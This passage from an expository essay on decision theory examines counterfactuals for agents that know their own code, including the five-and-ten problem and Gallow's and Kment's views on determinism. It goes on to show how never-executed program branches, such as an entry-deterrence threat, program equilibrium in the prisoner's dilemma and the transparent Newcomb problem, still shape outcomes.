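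Taylor had held this view but came to prefer the alternative, that a robot's source code depends on its policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the robot might make. Suppose the robot learns that its code is "A" and takes action X. If its policy had been to take Y on learning this, its code could not have been A, because A returns X. The code would have been something else, perhaps B, and the robot would have learned that instead. The past would also have been different, since the programmers must have written B.

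On this view, a proof that A returns X doesn't make "if I take Y" impossible, because the robot assumes that it would have had different code if it had taken Y. The drawback is that the robot's present observation can depend on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

Demski objects that the worlds in which the code is different may be misleading. For example, a program might choose between left and right many times and learn that left always gives a reward of 10. A world where the program had learned this and still went right is perhaps one where right usually gives 100. If the program uses that world to evaluate going right, it may go right in the real world, even though left gives more there.

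Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is even stranger, because one then has to imagine that a program designed to get the most money calculates that it should take the smaller sum. It is easier to imagine a program with a different aim. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to run into his problem. Taylor says the theory has yet to be worked out but thinks it is more promising than one that starts from a contradiction.

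Leong tries to avoid strange worlds by removing information. In the five-and-ten problem, a program could forget everything about itself except that it takes the five with some unknown probability *p* and the ten otherwise. It can then compare the possible values of *p* without knowing which is its own, and it can't prove that it won't take the ten. A program can also follow the rule of immediately taking any action it has proved it won't take. Leong regards this rule as a trick for acting as though the program had forgotten.

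Forgetting too much causes a different problem. In Leong's example, a player who takes one box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while a player who takes both will choose between nothing and $10 million. A player who has forgotten that they prefer more money can't predict their later choice, so neither option has a definite value. Leong suggests comparing policies that cover all three choices. This works here, but he has no general rule for deciding what to forget.

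### Supposing a different past or a broken law

A player made of atoms may have no algorithm that anyone could write down, but the problem remains if the laws of nature are deterministic. The laws and the initial conditions of the universe then settle what the player does. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, considers two claims about a player who could have chosen differently:

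1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

If you had chosen differently, it seems that the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe would still have been the same, since nobody's choice affects either. But the same laws and initial conditions lead to the same choice, so together these claims seem to imply that if you had chosen differently, you would have chosen the same. David Lewis gave up the claim about the laws and allowed a small violation of them, which philosophers call a miracle. Cian Dorr gave up the claim about the initial conditions and allowed them to differ.

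Either answer makes trouble for causal decision theory. Gallow adapts an example from Arif Ahmed in which a player is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. The player can take one of two bets:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

Since there are no miracles, *a* pays $10 and *b* pays $1. If Lewis is right, a player who takes *a* will think that taking *b* would have required a miracle and paid $11, and a player who takes *b* will think that taking *a* would have required a miracle and paid nothing. In both cases *b* looks better, so causal decision theory recommends the bet that is certain to pay less. A similar bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr's answer.

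Gallow keeps both claims but rejects the step that combines them. He evaluates each with its own causal model. One model contains the choice and whether there is a miracle. Neither influences the other, so we can suppose a different choice without supposing a miracle. The other model contains the choice and the initial conditions, and we can likewise change the choice while keeping the initial conditions fixed. Gallow doesn't allow a model with all three, because a model's variables must be free to take any combination of values, and the choice can't differ if the laws and initial conditions both stay the same.

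This makes *a* the right bet in both examples. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, doubts that we can keep the models apart, because if each correctly describes part of the world, it should be possible to join them. He also imagines a player who gets two offers, one that pays if the laws hold and one that pays if the initial conditions are as the player believes. On Gallow's theory, the player should accept both. But the theory doesn't settle whether to accept a single offer that depends on the laws and the initial conditions together, although this seems to be the same deal.

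Another of Schwarz's objections concerns how we describe the laws. Suppose a model specifies their general form but leaves one number open. A different choice is then compatible with that form and the actual initial conditions, because the number could have been different. The model can therefore imply that if you had bet that some historical event never happened, the event would never have happened. So Gallow also needs a rule about which descriptions a model may use.

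Kment holds fixed every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. One of his examples, also from Ahmed, shows why he departs from causal decision theory. Let P be the statement that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws make it certain that you won't raise your arm. You are sure that determinism is true, and you face these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
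|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Don't raise it | win $1 | lose $10 |

If we hold P fixed, raising your arm is always $9 better, just as taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. But P is false if you raise your arm, so you lose $1, and true if you don't, so you win $1. Raising your arm looks better only when you count outcomes you know to be impossible. Kment concludes that you should keep your arm down.

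His general rule is to evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. If you are certain that those facts settle what you will do, the rule gives the same values as evidential decision theory, and you should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If you are certain that they don't, it agrees with causal decision theory, and you should take both boxes.

Someone who is unsure about determinism should use a weighted average. Let *w* be the probability that the unaffected facts settle the choice, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both options. Taking one box is better by $979,000 if the facts settle the choice, and taking two is better by $1,000 if they don't. With these sums, one box is better overall whenever *w* × 979,000 is more than (1 − *w*) × 1,000, which is true if *w* is greater than about 0.1%.

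Kment's rule works for the player in Newcomb's problem because they don't yet know which choice the past and the laws have settled. The ferry program may already know. If, on a calm morning, it is certain of its code and its input, and that its computer works, then it is certain that the unaffected facts don't allow it to return "stay". The rule would evaluate staying on the assumption that those facts do allow it. That assumption has probability zero, so the value of staying is again undefined.

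## When a branch that is never run changes what happens

So far, nothing on the coast without storms has depended on the storm row of the ferry program. That row doesn't affect the weather, so the company could change it and the ferry would still sail every morning. But suppose an insurer reads the program before setting the yearly premium, and charges twice as much for a ferry that would sail into a storm. If a programmer changes the storm row from "stay" to "sail", the premium doubles, even though no storm ever comes.

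The case against unused branches relied on the premise that removing a branch doesn't change any events in a run that never reaches it. The insurance example is compatible with this premise, because the premium isn't part of the morning's run. But if a reader's response determines the program's next input, changing an unused branch can change which run happens.

### A price war that never happens

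Suppose a ferry company, the incumbent, has a route to itself, and a rival is deciding whether to start a competing service. A program sets the incumbent's fares. If the rival enters, the program can accommodate it by leaving fares high, or fight it by cutting fares so far that the rival loses money.

| What happens | Rival gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 10 |
| The rival enters and the program accommodates it | 4 | 4 |
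| The rival enters and the program fights | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the program would fight if the rival entered, and the rival has read it. The rival would get −2 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 10. The fight branch never runs, so fighting has probability zero. If a programmer replaces "fight" with "accommodate" and changes nothing else, the rival would get 4 by entering, so it enters, and the incumbent's payoff falls from 10 to 4.

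The fight branch never runs because its content keeps the rival from entering. If it contained "accommodate" instead, the rival would enter and the program would run the branch. The ferry's mooring instruction also never runs, but that is because of the climate, and rewriting the instruction would not bring a storm.

A dead branch, one that no input can reach, would not keep the rival out. If the fight instruction ran only when the rival had both entered and stayed out, a rival who understood the code would see that the instruction could never run, and would enter. So a competent reader of the code responds to what the program would do, not just to the word "fight" in its text.

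### Whether the incumbent would really fight

One objection is that the rival has no reason to believe the threat. Once the rival has entered, the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 4 from accommodating. A manager who could choose at that point would accommodate, and a rival who expects this will enter.

The textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) analyses a game with the same structure. Chicago School economists had argued that a monopolist could not keep rivals out by threatening a price war, because the war would hurt the monopolist more than sharing the market would. In Rasmusen's version, the incumbent earns 300 if it has the market to itself, 50 if it shares the market and nothing if it fights.

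Both games have two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. In one, the rival enters and the incumbent accommodates it. In the other, the rival stays out because the incumbent would fight. The second is an equilibrium because planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as the rival stays out.

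Game theorists exclude the second equilibrium by requiring subgame perfection. A subgame is, roughly, the part of a game from some point onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the subgame after entry, the incumbent does better by accommodating, so the second equilibrium, which relies on the threat to fight, is not subgame perfect.

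The objection is therefore consistent with unused branches affecting what happens. Rasmusen points out that a threat can influence players even if nobody carries it out, and that how players would respond to moves nobody makes is crucial to the moves they do make. The requirement applies to those unused responses, and the rival enters because it expects the incumbent to accommodate it.

The economist Reinhard Selten also tested such threats by allowing for mistakes. He developed the trembling-hand test in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). In this test, we imagine that each player thinks there is a small probability that someone will make a mistake, and ask whether the equilibrium still holds (Econlib biography).

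Suppose the rival means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability *e*. The incumbent's expected payoffs are then:

- If it would fight: 10 × (1 − *e*) + 1 × *e* = 10 − 9*e*.
- If it would accommodate: 10 × (1 − *e*) + 4 × *e* = 10 − 6*e*.

The two are equal if *e* is zero, but accommodating is better by 3*e* for any positive *e*. So the threat fails this test as well. The small probability here is the chance that the other player makes a mistake, unlike the ones an agent might assign to its own actions to avoid dividing by zero.

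### Code that the company cannot change

Both tests assume that the incumbent can still choose after the rival has entered, or that it can change its response without changing the rival's plans. Neither is true if the incumbent publishes its program in advance and cannot alter it.

Now the incumbent first installs a program, then the rival reads it and decides whether to enter, and then the program runs. After entry, nobody at the incumbent can choose between payoffs of 1 and 4, because the program carries out whichever instruction it contains. The incumbent's only choice is at the start, where installing "fight" leads to a payoff of 10 and installing "accommodate" leads to 4. Installing "fight" is therefore subgame perfect in the new game. Rasmusen recommends handling commitments by replacing an action with an earlier decision to commit to it.

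Small mistakes no longer make the threat fail either. With "fight" installed, the incumbent still expects 10 − 9*e*. With "accommodate" installed, the rival stays out only by mistake, so the incumbent expects 4 × (1 − *e*) + 10 × *e* = 4 + 6*e*. Installing "fight" is therefore better whenever *e* is below 0.4. The earlier calculation gave the opposite answer because it changed the incumbent's response without changing the rival's intention to stay out.

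The threat would be weaker if the incumbent's staff could rewrite the code after entry. The rival would then have to predict what the staff would do, as well as read the program. If it thinks the chance of a fight is *q*, entering is worth 4 × (1 − *q*) − 2 × *q* = 4 − 6*q*, so it stays out only if *q* is more than two thirds. The rival might also have signed contracts that force it to run the service whatever it reads. The program would then fight, and the incumbent would earn 1, which is 3 less than if it had accommodated.

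A company can make this kind of commitment without software. Rasmusen also considers a lawsuit brought only in the hope of a settlement. Suppose a trial would cost the plaintiff 10 in legal fees and win 6 on average. The plaintiff would drop the case before trial, so a defendant who knows this refuses to settle. But if the plaintiff has already paid the lawyer and can't get a refund, going to trial leaves the plaintiff 6 better off on average than dropping the case. A defendant who would spend 15 on a trial and lose another 6 on average would now pay up to 21 to settle, so the option of going to trial changes the payment even though no trial takes place.

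### Programs that read each other

In the entry game, only the incumbent has a program, and a person reads it. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), all the players submit programs, which can read one another. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits this idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and its further formal development to Tennenholtz. The idea relies on a program being both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

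Tennenholtz applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from the example of the two computers, each player earns $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the two programs have the same text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

The texts match, so both programs cooperate, and the instruction to defect never runs. If one player submitted anything else, the texts would differ and the other program would defect, leaving the player who switched with at most $1,000. Neither player can gain by changing programs, which makes this a program equilibrium.

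Now suppose one player deletes the unused instruction and submits only "Cooperate". The texts now differ, so the other program defects and the player who made the deletion gets nothing. If both players submitted "Cooperate", each would get $1,000,000, but either could then gain $1,000 by submitting "Defect" instead. The unused instruction makes such a change unprofitable.

The example shows more about programs' texts than about their functions. Adding a blank line to one program would also make the other defect, even though the blank line doesn't change what the first program does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing source code. Such programs treat two opponents alike if they act the same, so a blank line makes no difference.

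The original program never reaches the branch during the game, even if another program runs a copy in which the branch is used. Running a copy is often unnecessary, because a reader can work out what the branch would do from the code. The rival can do this by reading the word "fight" and the condition attached to it.

Tennenholtz extends the result to games with any number of players. A player's threat point is the highest payoff that player can guarantee when all the others try to keep it down. Tennenholtz proves that if the players' strategies can produce a set of payoffs that gives everyone at least their threat point, some program equilibrium produces it too. Everyone submits the same program, which plays its part in the agreed plan if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player by holding their payoff to the threat point. With five players, each copy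 contains 20 punishment instructions, four for each possible offender, and none of them runs if everyone submits the program.

In the entry game, the rival can be sure of 0 by staying out, and the incumbent can be sure of at least 4 by accommodating. Unused branches can therefore support either the outcome in which the rival gets 0 and the incumbent gets 10 or the one in which both get 4. The theorem shows which outcomes unused branches can support, but it doesn't predict which branches the players will write.

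### The transparent Newcomb problem

In the entry game, the program's input is the rival's decision, which depends on the program. The input depends on the program even more closely in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. Box A still contains $1,000 and box B contains $1,000,000 or nothing, but both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B after seeing that it is full. Suppose first that she is never wrong.

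The agent's function has one row for seeing box B full and another for seeing it empty. There are four possibilities:

| If B is full, the agent takes | If B is empty, the agent takes | What the agent sees | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| only B | only B | full | $1,000,000 |
| only B | both | full | $1,000,000 |
| both | only B | empty | $0 |
| both | both | empty | $1,000 |

An agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full never sees it full, so its "full" row is never used. Yet that row is why the box is empty. If we changed the row to "only B", the agent would see a full box and receive $1,000,000.

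On the calm coast, we could hold the input at "calm" and consider all nine functions, because the weather didn't depend on which function the ferry had. Here, we can't hold the input at "full" and consider all four functions. If *g* is the agent's function, the rule for the input is:

- "full" if *g*(full) = only B;
- "empty" if *g*(full) = both.

Holding the input at "full" therefore excludes the last two lines of the table. Asking what an agent would get by seeing a full box and taking both means asking about a combination that the problem rules out.

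This also makes it more important to distinguish learning an input from setting it. An observer who learns that the agent has seen a full box can conclude that its function returns "only B" for "full". If a helper put $1,000,000 in box B after the predictor left, the agent would also see a full box, but this would be no evidence about its function. An agent with "both" in that row would then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Its "full" row is not dead, because the agent can still reach it if somebody overrides the predictor.

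### Whether only the reader's belief matters

Perhaps the outcome depends only on what the reader believes about the unused branch, not on the branch itself. If the rival mistakenly believes that an accommodating program would fight, the rival stays out, and the incumbent gets 10 even though its program has no fight branch.

| The program would | The rival believes it would | What happens | Incumbent gets |
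|---|---|---|---|
| fight | fight | the rival stays out | 10 |
| fight | accommodate | the rival enters and the program fights | 1 |
| accommodate | fight | the rival stays out | 10 |
| accommodate | accommodate | the rival enters and the program accommodates it | 4 |

The table supports part of this reply. The rival's decision depends only on what it believes, so a successful bluff is as good as a real threat. A real threat that the rival doesn't know about is worse than no threat, because it leads to a price war.

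But the reply assumes that the belief and the branch can always vary separately. If the rival reads the program accurately, only the first and last lines can occur. Changing the branch then changes the belief, and through it the rival's decision and the incumbent's payoff. Similarly, a thermostat turns on the heating because of a reading, and a false reading would have the same effect, but the temperature of the room still matters as long as the thermometer works.

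Installing "fight" is better as long as the rival reads the program correctly more than 60% of the time. The calculation is the same as for mistaken entry, with *e* as the probability that the rival misreads the program.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, makes the same comparison for the transparent Newcomb problem with predictors of different accuracy. Assume that the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty. With the amounts above, its average winnings are as follows:

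| Predictor's accuracy | Would take only B if it were full | Would take both if B were full |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 60% | $600,400 | $401,000 |
| 99% | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

At 50% accuracy, the prediction is no better than a coin toss, so the agent's function has no effect on what the box contains, and taking both boxes wins slightly more. Above about 50.03%, taking only the full box wins more. At 99%, an agent that would take both boxes sees a full one about once in 100 tries and leaves with $1,001,000, but it sees an empty one the other 99 times.

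So the reply is correct about how the branch has its effect, and it explains why a branch nobody reads, such as the ferry's storm row before the insurer arrived, has none. But it doesn't show that a branch is irrelevant when someone reads it accurately.

### Taking both visible boxes

Someone could accept all of this and still think that an agent who sees that the box is full should take both boxes, because the million is already there and taking both adds $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is the most common view, though they disagree with it.

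Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't affect what is in them. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking both if the predictor is very reliable but not perfect, because an agent that can already see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice. But if the agent is certain that the predictor is perfect, taking both after seeing a full box has probability zero, so calculating the expected value of doing so again requires dividing by zero.

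Kocurek also thinks that, intuitively, the agent should take both, since otherwise it gives up money. He reports that Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill have each devised variants in which giving up the money looks even harder to defend. These critics object to functional decision theory. Under that theory, an agent looking at a full box supposes that the box would probably have been empty if its function returned "both", so it takes only box B.

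The objection resembles the one about fighting after entry. Topper calls such choices "subgame imperfect" and reports that opponents see no sense in trying to make a bad situation less likely when already in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A passenger who has reached the city gains nothing by paying, just as an agent with a full box gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. But a person who would refuse to pay in the city will probably never get there. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems equivalent and ask why some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes.

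One possible answer is that the passenger made a promise, whereas nobody promised the predictor anything. That may explain why people's intuitions about the two problems differ, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention the moral overtones. But it doesn't help a critic who thinks only the payoffs matter, since both problems offer a benefit worth $1,000,000 to those who would later give up $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that followers of causal and evidential decision theory would bind themselves in advance to take one box if they could, and that if this is rational, it should be rational to act as though one had done it. An agent following evidential decision theory would even pay for a blindfold, because if it could not see into box B, it would take only that box, and an accurate predictor would have filled it. Some causal decision theorists accept that it can be rational to commit in advance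 and also rational, without a commitment, to choose differently when the time comes.

Topper tried to settle the matter by simulating 3,000 agents, half following causal decision theory and half following functional decision theory. The more an agent earned, the more likely it was to be copied and the less likely it was to be removed. When the predictor was right 99% of the time, functional decision theory soon took over. When Topper chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, functional decision theory took over in three of six runs.

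The simulation confirms that the disposition to take one box earns more when predictions are accurate enough. But a critic can accept this, because the simulation rewards agents for their whole function, including the effect of the "full" row on what they see. The critic's claim is about an agent for whom that effect has already happened. Similarly, the manager of an incumbent that forgot to publish its program can wish the incumbent had installed "fight" and still accommodate the rival who has just entered.

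With a perfect predictor, every agent who faces a full box has a function that returns "only B" in that situation. The critics would have to say that all of these agents should take both boxes. They can say this consistently if they add that the agents profit from having an irrational rule. But a programmer who wants the million can't use the advice, because writing "both" in the "full" row would empty the box.
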